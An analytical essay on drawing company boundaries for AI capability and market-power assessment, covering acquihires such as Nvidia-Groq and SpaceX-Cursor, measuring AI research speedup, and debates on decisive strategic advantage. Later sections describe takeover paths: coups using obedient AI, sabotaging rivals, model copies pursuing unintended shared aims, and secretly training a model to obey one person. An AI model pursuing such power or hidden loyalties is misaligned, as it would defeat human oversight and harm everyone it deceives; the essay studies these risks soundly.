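The CMA's figures also show how one boundary can affect another. For its 25% share-of-supply test, it counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. On that basis, Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70% of visits. Material influence is less than control, so it would be misleading to say that Microsoft controls that share.

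### When the staff are the firm

Microsoft's defence that this was just hiring has support outside the company. In an essay for the competition-policy publication ProMarket, Pittock explains why this defence usually succeeds. Competition law treats workers as an input that employers buy. Firms should be free to bid for them, and workers free to accept. The authorities worry more about agreements between employers not to poach staff or raise wages.

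According to Pittock, that approach makes sense when a firm's strength is spread across factories, brands, patents and employees. A carmaker can lose an engineer and still make cars. But in a start-up developing advanced models, a few researchers may account for almost all of the firm's ability to compete. A rival that hires them then absorbs a competitor, even though each contract looks like ordinary hiring. She also thinks that merger review alone won't solve the problem if the authorities still treat the team as an input during the review.

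Pittock's argument depends on the claim that computing power and data are increasingly available as commodities, which is doubtful for the largest developers. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to secure chips over many years, and researchers who left would not take those contracts with them. Even Inflection's team had helped build what it called one of the world's largest computing clusters. The argument works best for small firms that own little and rent computing power they could easily replace. To judge whether hiring a company's staff amounts to buying the company, an assessor therefore needs to know what the remaining staff could still do, as well as the proportion who left.

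One argument against treating such deals as mergers is that people aren't assets. Pittock cites the writer Kevin Kwok, who insists that the deals really are hires. Pittock also cites a related legal argument that a company can't lock up talent as it can a factory, because employees can leave for another rival or start a new firm. If hiring away a company's best people were enough to make a merger, staff at a successful start-up would find it harder to accept better jobs.

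Pittock answers that later departures don't bring back the start-up, its funding or the experiments it would have run. After the team's resignations, for example, Sorrel has lost most of what it bought, but the small firm is still gone. The loss of an independent competitor can therefore outlast the buyer's gain in capability.

Kazimirov, also in ProMarket, proposes a compromise that protects employees better. He calls these deals "quasi-mergers" and compares three from 2024, in which Google, Microsoft and Amazon hired staff from Character, Inflection and Adept respectively and took non-exclusive licences to their technology. After the deals, all three start-ups stopped developing language models and worked only on applications. Kazimirov considers Google's deal the most likely to harm competition and Amazon's the least. He would require a company that absorbs a developer in this way to give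 up a proportionate amount of control over other developers it relies on, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. He rejects court orders that would stop employees moving.

An assessor who wants to respect this freedom can treat payment to the former employer as a useful clue. A company that recruits ten people normally pays only those ten people. If it also pays their start-up for a licence and a promise not to sue, the start-up's owners have taken part in a sale, whatever the terms of the employment contracts.

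### Windsurf, Scale AI and Groq

Later deals resemble Microsoft's to different degrees. In Google's deal with the coding start-up Windsurf, the founders and part of the research team moved to Google, but Windsurf remained a company. By the CMA's reasoning, Google may have acquired part of a business, but an assessor should not count all of Windsurf as part of Google, because some of the people who could continue the work stayed at Windsurf.

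Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, is less like the Inflection case. Its founder left for Meta in June 2025 as part of a $14 billion deal, according to news coverage that US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal cite in a letter to the competition authorities. Hiring one person can't account for that price, so an assessor has to find out what else Meta received, such as shares, data or the right to buy services, and apply the appropriate rule to each. Hiring the founder does not amount to hiring the firm if the data business can run without him.

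Nvidia's deal with the chip start-up Groq most resembles Microsoft's. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) write that Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to pay $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip designs and to hire many of its key employees, including the chief executive. Reuters gives the price as $17 billion, according to PYMNTS's *US Justice Department Examines Nvidia’s $17 Billion Groq Deal* (2026). Groq remained formally independent, and Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq* reports that the companies did not file the deal for competition review.

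The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia and Groq structured their deal to avoid a review. That may be hard to prove. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* points out that US law generally looks for a change in control of a company, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. Such deals are easier to review under British law because it defines an enterprise by its activities. Nvidia's description of the deal as an example of the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs may be true, but it doesn't explain the choice of structure.

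The structure of the deal hardly matters for a capability assessment, because Nvidia can use Groq's designs and now employs the people who know them best. Groq may also keep some capability, since it can license the same designs to others. An assessor can count one design for two companies without error, because both can use it at the same time. This doesn't work for chips, since two companies can't both run a full workload on the same chip at once.

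Nvidia's strength in AI chips may also inflate the deal's results. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that investigators have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more of its AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, strong sales of those processors would partly reflect Nvidia's market power in AI chips and would be poor evidence that its engineers had improved Groq's technology.

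### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026, in a merger that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, SpaceX gained the Grok models, the Colossus data centres and the social network X. Because SpaceX had been a rocket and satellite company, its headline growth as an AI developer is measured from close to zero and is not a useful figure.

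The like-for-like figure is more informative. Epoch AI estimates that computing power at the two Colossus sites grew about 2.5 times between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. This growth is not evidence that the merger made xAI grow faster, because large data centres take time to build and xAI had probably planned much of the expansion already. Elon Musk ran both companies before the merger, so an assessor who treated everything under his direction as one group would not have recorded a purchase.

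SpaceX next bought its coding partner, Cursor. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports that the companies' April 2026 partnership agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion break-up fee. SpaceX exercised the option in June and paid in its own shares. The purchase closed on 14 August.

The closing date of SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor is a poor guide to when SpaceX gained Cursor's capabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor and SpaceX's AI division had already built Grok 4.5 together in July. A capability assessment of SpaceX that month should have included Cursor's contribution to Grok, even though Cursor was still a separate company.

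An acquisition can also make a company's own growth look larger than it was. Cursor's annual revenue rate rose from $1 billion to about $4 billion in the year before SpaceX bought it, growth that Cursor achieved itself with some help from the partnership towards the end. Morgan Stanley has projected that Cursor could add $13 billion to SpaceX's revenue by 2027. If it does, SpaceX's accounts will show a $13 billion gain from before the purchase, but only about $9 billion of that will be growth under SpaceX's ownership.

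A company that buys another doesn't always gain access to everything the acquired company could use. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of control. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms because Twitter had broken a contract after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

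OpenAI also had reason to weaken a competitor, and Musk was suing it at the time, so its explanation may be incomplete. The effect would have been small. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* notes that customers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts or reached the models through other clouds. Anthropic, whose models handled a large share of Cursor's traffic, promised more computing power for them. If Anthropic had left instead, Cursor would have been worth much less to SpaceX.

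OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the product Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their output, and covers the advanced Astra model. Removing OpenAI's models from an assessment of SpaceX's capability in August would have been premature, although the risk of losing access was real.

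### Data, users and safety promises

When a company buys all the shares in another, the purchased company remains the same legal person. It normally keeps its contracts and data, now under the buyer's control, unless a contract contains a clause like OpenAI's. In an acquihire, the contracts and data stay with the company the staff left. Microsoft told the CMA that it had not taken over Pi, its users or their data. The users stayed with Inflection, which had lost almost everyone who built the product. By August 2024, Inflection was planning to limit how many messages free users could send while it concentrated on business customers, and to let them export their conversations.

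Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers publish and download AI models and data, would cost about $12.93 billion. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that $11.9 billion would go to investors and up to about $1 billion would go toward retaining employees. The retention money suggests Nvidia doesn't think paying the owners will be enough to keep the staff.

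Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. Nvidia expects it to close in the first half of 2027, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Until it closes, a capability assessment of Nvidia should leave Hugging Face out, unless the companies already share work as SpaceX and Cursor did. A forecast for late 2027 could include Hugging Face and give a probability that the purchase will have closed.

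Even after the deal closes, Hugging Face's size would be weak evidence of Nvidia's capability. UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* cites Nvidia's figures that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform and have shared at least 3 million models. Nvidia and its competitors can already download the public models. The deal would give Nvidia the power to decide how the platform ranks, stores and distributes them. Justice Department officials have asked whether it would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, a question that belongs in a concentration assessment.

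Nvidia has promised that the platform will stay open to other companies' models, clouds and chips. A new owner can usually change a policy that no contract protects, so users have to judge whether that promise will last. The same is true of voluntary safety commitments. If Sorrel buys a developer that has promised to test every model for a month before release, Sorrel may be able to drop the policy the next day. If Sorrel only hires the developer's researchers, Sorrel has made no such promise, and the developer may have no one left to run the tests. An assessor should check who made each promise, who can enforce it and whether the people needed to keep it are still there.

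### Research progress from AI, staff and chips

AI companies face a related problem when they measure how much AI speeds up their own research. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that is attributable to AI. The doubling must be sustained so that a single jump, such as one from the arrival of a strong team, doesn't count. The requirement that AI cause the doubling is meant to exclude progress from more staff and chips.

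One way to apply such a condition is to estimate what the additional staff and chips would have achieved anyway. Suppose Sorrel's pace of progress rises to 2.4 times its earlier level, while its research staff grows by 1.5 times and its research computing by 3 times. A simple model is:

2.4 = AI effect × 1.5ᵃ × 3ᵇ

The exponents a and b measure how strongly progress responds to more staff and more chips. If the exponent for staff is 0.4, 1% more staff speeds up progress by about 0.4%.

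| Value of a and b | Effect of staff and chips | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.83 | 1.31 |
| 0.3 | 1.57 | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | 2.06 |

Sorrel crosses the threshold only in the last row, though its research is the same in every row. Its managers don't know the exponents precisely and would have a reason to prefer values that kept the company below the threshold. The remaining effect also includes human ideas and published work from other companies, so even a figure above 2 wouldn't prove that AI had doubled the pace.

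The effects of chips and AI are also hard to separate because AI agents run on chips. Suppose, leaving staff aside, that Sorrel's new chips alone would raise its research pace from 1 to 1.2, AI tools alone would raise it to 1.5, and both together raise it to 2.4. If Sorrel removed the AI tools and kept the chips, its pace would fall from 2.4 to 1.2, so AI doubles it. If Sorrel had introduced the tools before buying the chips, they would have raised its pace only from 1 to 1.5. The comparison with today's chips is better for measuring how much research now depends on AI. Neither order is clearly right for dividing the credit for the past year's growth.

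An experiment would be more convincing than a formula. Sorrel could pick some projects at random, withhold AI tools from them and compare their results with those of the other projects. This would keep staff and chips roughly equal between the groups, but researchers who have become used to the tools might work more slowly without them than they did before they had them. Projects also share discoveries, so the group without AI tools would still benefit from them indirectly.

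Faster work on individual tasks can speed up research as a whole by much less. If coding takes half of Sorrel's research time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole process takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the earlier time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace if everything else took as long as before.

Buying a team that already used AI well would also raise Sorrel's average pace without changing how its existing researchers worked. To correct for this, Sorrel should add the team's earlier progress to the starting figure, as it did with Alder's chips. If Sorrel doubled its pace entirely by hiring people and buying chips, it would stay below a threshold like Anthropic's, even though its models would become more dangerous just as quickly.

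## What counts as a company's own growth in arguments about world dominance

When Sorrel buys Alder, Sorrel grows, but the world has no more chips or engineers than before. Some people who worry about AI expect a single project to grow until nobody else can stop it. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, calls this position a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it ever tries.

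The definition compares one actor with everyone else, so moving a resource across the actor's boundary changes both sides of the comparison. Suppose Larch uses 10% of the world's computing power, all rented from Northgate, and Northgate keeps another 20% for itself. If Northgate backs Larch in a bid for dominance, the two have 30% against everyone else's 70%, but if Northgate cuts Larch off, Larch has no computing power. The use rule credits Larch with 10%, which is reasonable for forecasting next month's training run, when Northgate has no reason to interfere. A claim about world domination needs a stricter rule that counts only what Larch could keep using after outsiders realised what it was doing and tried to stop it.

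### Local growth or shared growth

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether rapid AI progress would happen inside one team or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next, so one team's system might go from obscurity to overwhelming power with little outside help. Hanson expected many teams to advance together, because they would buy, copy and share parts of each other's systems.

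The project's boundary is fairly easy to draw if Yudkowsky is right that most of the growth happens in one team's machines. If Hanson is right that a team's growth depends on its suppliers, customers and rivals, an assessor has to work out how much of that growth the team could keep without them.

People who expect shared growth often cite Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who said the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted that forecast for the sake of argument but still saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

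### Kokotajlo's four claims

Kokotajlo claims that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910.

One reader objected that German tanks would have run out of fuel, and that the Europe of 1910 could not have supplied enough petrol, steel or munitions of the right quality. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, but later conceded that the reader might be right. The objection concerns what counts as part of Germany, because its military strength in 1939 depended partly on trading partners that would not have travelled back in time with it.

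He also claims that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs. If progress is 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead gives the same advantage as a 30-year lead used to. At 100 times the speed, a lead of less than four months would be enough.

The third claim is that leaks and spying won't speed up nearly as much, because people and institutions will still be slow. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

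The fourth is that a leading project won't have to earn money much sooner than AI projects did in 2019. Kokotajlo points out that DeepMind had never made a profit by then and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. But this example applies only to a project that can rely on a parent company's money. Larch has no rich parent company, so it could keep its discoveries to itself for years only if investors or a government funded it.

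Another reader noticed that the first claim is about countries, while the third and fourth are about companies. A country with one company 30 years ahead of its time is not itself 30 years ahead. A fairer test of the analogy would be to ask whether a single company sent back 30 years could take over the world, or enable its host country to do so.

### Private and public ideas

Kokotajlo's toy model is meant to show that a project can pull ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. Each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. It can use the ideas it has hoarded and all published ideas.

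Suppose the world discovers 100 ideas a year. The leading project finds 12 of them and each of its four rivals finds 10, and all five hoard what they find. Everyone else finds the other 48 and publishes them. After three years, the projects can use these numbers of ideas:

| Project | Published ideas | Hoarded ideas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| Each rival alone | 144 | 30 | 174 |
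| Four rivals sharing their hoards | 144 | 120 | 264 |

The leader has more ideas than any other single project, although it made only 12% of the discoveries. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones, the leader's advantage will grow even faster.

The last row is the obvious weakness. Kokotajlo thinks a coalition to share AI research would be harder to form than a trade embargo, because research depends more on a few talented people talking in person. He adds that a successful coalition would itself count as one project, so one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage. This stretches the boundary so far that "one project" could mean four companies or most of the industry. Kokotajlo thinks the description would still fit if only a few people controlled the coalition, which makes control the test of what counts as a project.

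### Can a hoarder pay its bills?

In the comments on the post, Christiano objected that projects pay for access to each other's private technology, in addition to using their own ideas and published ones. In the example, if the four rivals license everything to one another, each of them can use 264 ideas, and the leader, with 180, falls from first place to last. The leader would need chips, power and factories even if every idea were public, and a project that refuses to sell anything has less money to buy them than rivals that sell.

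Kokotajlo was unsure what Christiano meant by trading, and asked whether paying for access to another party's technology counted. If it does, a project with enough funding can buy what it needs and keep its own discoveries secret. In the example, it would then have 300 ideas, more than the coalition.

That makes the dispute largely about where the money comes from. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that investors could keep up. If AI research made the economy grow that fast, he expected at least 10% of world output to go into the research, more than even Google could afford without earning something in the short term. Kokotajlo accepted that this was a problem. Suppose a group of investors holds 1% of the world's wealth in cash to support a project that sells nothing. If everyone else's wealth doubles every year, the investors' share will fall to about an eighth of 1% after three years.

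Wei Dai suggested that the leader could sell services without revealing how they work, as Google does with its search engine. Anthropic does roughly the same when it sells access to Claude but does not release the model. Kokotajlo proposed that a government might tax the growing economy and spend the money on a secret project, whose budget would then grow with the economy. In that case the actor is the state, because the project could not keep its lead without the power to tax.

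Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. Christiano's doubts were about smaller entities, such as companies.

### The flaw Kokotajlo found

In his review, Kokotajlo also says he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, a mistake that, as far as he could tell, none of the commenters had found.

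Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year. The lead is worth three years. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas are worth less than four months. More generally:

new lead in time = old lead in time × (growth of the hoard ÷ growth of the rival's pace)

If both projects make all their own progress, the leader's hoard of ideas grows in step with the pace of progress, and the lead stays at three years. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas and gets the rest from public sources, the situation is like a strong wind providing 90% of both cars' acceleration. The distance still increases a little,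 but the gap in time becomes much smaller.

The argument still fails under Kokotajlo's second claim, that a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. In this example, a 30-year lead at the old pace and a 3-year lead at the new pace both equal 3,000 ideas, but the leader is only 300 ideas ahead. One reader asked whether a decisive advantage might depend on ideas instead of time, and Kokotajlo allowed that it might. That wouldn't change the result here, because the leader has a tenth of the lead it needs by either measure.

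He concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that the more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for any one project to reach a decisive advantage. But he thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a speed-up lasting several years would probably be enough for a single corporation to reach one.

That 30% depends on which research counts as the corporation's own. Suppose Sorrel's staff produce 18% of the relevant research, and a partner that licenses its results to both Sorrel and Alder produces another 12%. A capability assessment of Sorrel should include all 30%, because Sorrel can use it. For Kokotajlo's argument, the figure is 18%, because the partner's research helps Alder just as much. If Sorrel bought the partner and ended Alder's licence, its figure would rise to 30% without any new discoveries. Sorrel's like-for-like growth would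 be zero, but the purchase would increase its lead as much as producing the same research itself.

### Seventeen doublings

The 30-year lead in Kokotajlo's argument comes from large countries, which were already a sizeable part of the world. One reader pointed out that a project spending a billion dollars a year is only about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so a lead that would be decisive for Britain might not be decisive for the project. The number of doublings it needs to match the world's present income is:

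log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6

If a 30-year technological lead can make up for the last three doublings, about 14 doublings still need explaining. The table uses a world income of $100 trillion a year.

| Starting size, per year | Share of the world | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.001% | 16.6 |
| $50 billion | 0.05% | 11.0 |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 6.6 |
| $25 trillion | 25% | 2.0 |

The world economy also grows while a project is catching up with it. A project that doubles every year would catch up in a little over 17 years if the world economy grew by 3% a year, but would take about 33 years if the world economy doubled every two years. A general boom therefore brings a project closer to dominance only to the extent that the project grows faster than everyone else.

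Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor measure of how close an actor is to taking over. He estimates that Hernán Cortés had less than 1/100,000 of the region's income when he landed in Mexico, yet Cortés ruled the region three years later. Francisco Pizarro soon did something similar in Peru. These cases show that a small force can win without first matching its opponent's economy. But Cortés fought alongside many thousands of Indigenous allies, so a count of his own men understates the force that won. To explain his victory, we largely need to explain how he got others to fight for him. For an AI project, we likewise need to explain how a small organisation gets customers, investors, suppliers or a government to make it large.

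### Outgrowing the world without a war

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a leader in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without military force. Its author, Tom Davidson, starts with countries. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative size stays the same. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do most work, because a larger economy could then build more workers, whose output would pay for still more.

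He represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The equation follows from assuming that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose two economies of 60 and 40 units don't trade or share technology, and k is 0.001 a year. The first initially grows at 6% a year and the second at 4%.

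| Year | First economy | Second economy | First economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Soon after this, the first economy would become infinite, which is impossible, so the equation must fail at some point. The argument only requires the equation to hold long enough for a modest lead to become overwhelming.

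Free trade between the two economies undermines the simple version of the argument, because they then behave more like one economy of 100 units and initially grow at 10%, faster than either could alone. The relevant unit is therefore the trading bloc. The United States has about 25% of world output. In this model, that share would fall to 10% in ten years if the country tried to grow alone while everyone else traded. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can cut the others off without falling behind.

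He thinks the United States could reach that point by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so whether "the leader" meets the condition today depends on whether the term includes those allies.

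Cutting off trade would still reduce a country's output, because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines every country's output temporarily falling to a third of its previous level. If all countries' output fell by the same proportion, a country that began with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and its government might accept the temporary loss in return for lasting dominance. It might also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

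### Copying and location

Forethought treats the spread of technology as the most serious objection. A country behind the frontier can copy what the leader has to invent. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its output, and customers who buy a robot can take it apart. To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales, which would make its country poorer but increase the country's share of the future world economy.

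After the essay appeared, Kokotajlo argued in a discussion with Davidson that copying might be too slow to matter. German engineers working at human speed would need months or years to copy a product from an economy progressing 100 times as fast, and by then the product would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the Germans would have AI too, and that copying from clues should speed up at least as much as inventing from scratch. He conceded that the Germans might still fail to keep up if their AI was six months behind the frontier and progress was fast enough.

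Davidson also expects much of the new manufacturing to happen outside the leading country, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere and American AI companies would compete to sell them advice. Gross domestic product counts production where it takes place, so robots made with the help of an American model in an American-owned factory in Germany would count towards Germany's output. The ownership rule would count them as American. For a claim about dominance, location may matter more than ownership, because German officials could tax the factory, inspect it or take it over.

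A country could also grow by using resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could grow enormously without taking anything from another country's present economy. Davidson isn't sure this would create a dominant power. A country with 60% of the world economy might get only 60% of the new energy, unless the first to arrive could keep out the others. Capturing this energy would be more likely to make an existing lead permanent.

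### One company and $400 trillion of machines

In an appendix, Forethought considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. Davidson thinks this is unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then protecting its lead by buying most of the available computing power, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging rivals. The monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's thinking capacity, adjusted for quality, but it would still need factories, robots and power stations to turn that into more than half of world output.

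The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Davidson generously gives the company $1 trillion of it and nine months before a rival catches up. If the company's machines could build copies of themselves every month, it would have:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

He had estimated a one-year doubling time for the period soon after human-level AI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. He later added that machines might double faster if the company's AI had first gone through a burst of self-improvement.

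Buying existing machines closes the gap faster per dollar than building new ones, because each purchase also reduces what everyone else owns. The company would need to buy about $200 trillion of the existing stock to own half of it, or build $400 trillion of new machines to match it. At $1 trillion a year, the purchases would still take two centuries.

Buying control instead of full ownership could make this cheaper. With a bare majority of the shares in the firms that own the machines, the company could direct $200 trillion of capital for a little over $100 trillion. If it held those shares through other firms in which it also had a bare majority, the cost would fall to about $50 trillion. But it would control this capital only as long as courts and governments respected its votes, and a company visibly buying up half of the world's industry would give them a strong reason to stop respecting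 them. Shares that a government could cancel don't meet the stricter test that a claim about dominance requires.

Key suppliers could also resist. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. ASML could demand a large part of the profits, and if the leader refused, ASML could wait six months and deal with the next company to develop similar AI. Kokotajlo thought the leader might get around ASML by stealing its data, bribing its staff or offering its suppliers more money. Davidson doubted that hacking would work and expected the alternatives to take many months. He took more seriously the possibility that the leader would sabotage its rivals for years, because then ASML would have no other company to wait for.

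It is easier for a company's managers to refuse a sale that would help competitors than for a government to stop thousands of firms from making such sales. Davidson therefore expects copying to be less of a problem for a company. This advantage over a country depends on the company acting as a single decision-maker.

### The evidence from Anthropic's revenue

By 2026, Anthropic's growth seemed fast enough to make the argument less abstract. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, according to *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay written after a public exchange between the investor Gavin Baker and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas and Dario Amodei. An actor reaches "escape velocity" if its power becomes self-sustaining before the actors it threatens can recognise the danger and organise against it.

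Going from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months means doubling about every two months. If that continued, Anthropic would reach $1 trillion in a little over nine months and match the world's present income in less than two years. According to the essay, Amodei expects revenue on the scale of $1 trillion, possibly within one to two years, which would require doubling roughly every three to five months. Five months of growth is very weak evidence for either forecast, because a young company can grow rapidly by winning customers in an existing market, and the number of those customers is limited.

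Revenue is also a bad measure of how far a company has outgrown others, because much of it goes to suppliers. The rent Anthropic pays for its chips makes SpaceX, a rival developer, larger too. Anthropic's sales growth also means that more customers are using its models to become more productive. Kokotajlo imagined leading companies keeping their discoveries to themselves. Rapid revenue growth is closer to the scenario Christiano described, in which the leader has to sell to keep up.

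The essay gives more weight to how quickly others respond. Its historical examples are Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, each of which expanded until it slowed and its opponents had time to unite. It treats Meta's price cuts, a group of large companies promoting openly available models, and the US government's disputes with Anthropic as possible early signs of a similar reaction. Opposing coalitions remained more powerful than Anthropic when the essay appeared. Anthropic's heavy dependence on its cloud providers strengthens that point, since some companies with a reason to resist it also supply its chips.

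A commenter on the essay argued that faster AI agents wouldn't necessarily make firms larger on Coase's theory, because they would lower the costs of both internal organisation and market transactions. But the commenter also suggested that copies of the same model may trust and understand each other better than models from different developers. If so, coordination would become especially easy within one developer, and that developer could grow much larger than past companies.

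This argument has a gap, because copies of a model don't all work for the company that trained it. Northgate runs Larch's model for its own customers. If identical models cooperate well wherever they run, Northgate and its customers also benefit, and they may find it easier to deal with each other. Larch alone would have the advantage only if it kept its best model for itself or if the copies put Larch's interests ahead of those of the customers using them.

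### People and AI systems inside the company

A company may not have a single set of aims, a possibility missing from these arguments so far. Its shareholders may want it to sell its best model immediately, while its chief executive wants to keep the model secret and its safety staff want to delay it. If the shareholders can replace the chief executive, a three-year plan to hoard discoveries may end in the first year without profits. Anthropic's voting arrangements make it harder for ordinary shareholders to replace its chief executive, but its founders and its trust could still disagree.

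Davidson raises a similar problem for trading blocs. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 might later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a strong government could prevent this. The equivalent in a company would be a few executives using it to gain power and then excluding their colleagues.

Forethought describes how this could happen in a country. A small group stages a coup and uses obedient AI systems to automate the government and much of the economy. The group then has unprecedented control, including the ability to block trade that would help other countries catch up. Officials, soldiers and workers normally limit what a leader can do by refusing to cooperate, and AI systems that always obey would remove that limit.

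When most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023, the board couldn't ignore them because the company needed their work. Suppose an AI company called Sorrel has 2,000 employees, including three executives who can give its AI systems any instruction. While the employees still do most of the research, the executives need their cooperation, and treating Sorrel as one actor is a reasonable approximation. If the AI systems do nearly all the research and only the three executives can see what they are working on, the other 1,997 employees no longer have much influence over the company. An assessor should then treat the three executives as the actor and the other employees as some of the people they might act against.

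The assessor would need to find out who can give instructions to the most capable models, whether anyone else sees those instructions, and how many people would have to agree before Sorrel could use the models for something its board had not approved. If one person can use them this way alone and unobserved, that person could control Sorrel's whole share of the world's computing power, at least until someone notices. If every such use needs the approval of people who answer to different bosses, the small group has much less power than the company.

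The dominant actor may also be larger than a company. In the comments on the escape-velocity essay, its author suggests that if the leading laboratories stay close together, the most likely dominant actor is a combination of groups within the US government and a few critical groups of developers at those companies. No single corporate group or government department would contain all of them.

Kokotajlo thinks the small group may not be human. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he pictures a corporation taking over the government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some underhand methods, rather than fighting a war against the United States. Usually, he pictures this happening after AI systems have taken over the corporation. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that a handful of superintelligent AI systems would effectively control everything, and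 that nobody yet knows how to specify their values. A few companies might each run a million copies of their best models, but he would count all the copies of a model as one mind if they have the same goals.

It is uncertain whether the copies would act together. They might receive different instructions and information, and copies working for competing customers might pursue opposing goals. Evidence that AI agents have acted without authorisation doesn't settle this, because an agent can break a rule while pursuing the task it was given. If the copies did share an aim that their developer had not intended, the company's boundary would be the wrong one for measuring their power. They could use Sorrel's chips until Sorrel's staff noticed, along with any chips on which Northgate or a government ran the same model.

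A person could gain the same reach by secretly training Sorrel's model to obey him, even if he owned no shares and managed no one. Every customer that installed the model would extend his power, and Sorrel's directors would be among those he deceived.

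## Acts of contractors, evaluators and AI agents

When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, an assessor has to decide which company is responsible. Assessors can't divide responsibility for the act among companies as they would a stock of chips, because several companies may each have been able to prevent all of the harm. Courts already have rules for deciding when a person's act counts as a company's, and these rules are broadly similar in common-law countries such as Britain and the United States.

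### Employees, contractors and duties that stay with the company

Under vicarious liability, an employer is legally responsible for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a Larch technician carelessly cuts a neighbour's power cable while installing servers, Larch has to pay for the damage. It usually has to pay even if she was ignoring its instructions on how to do the job, but not if she hit the neighbour's wall while borrowing the company van for a weekend trip.

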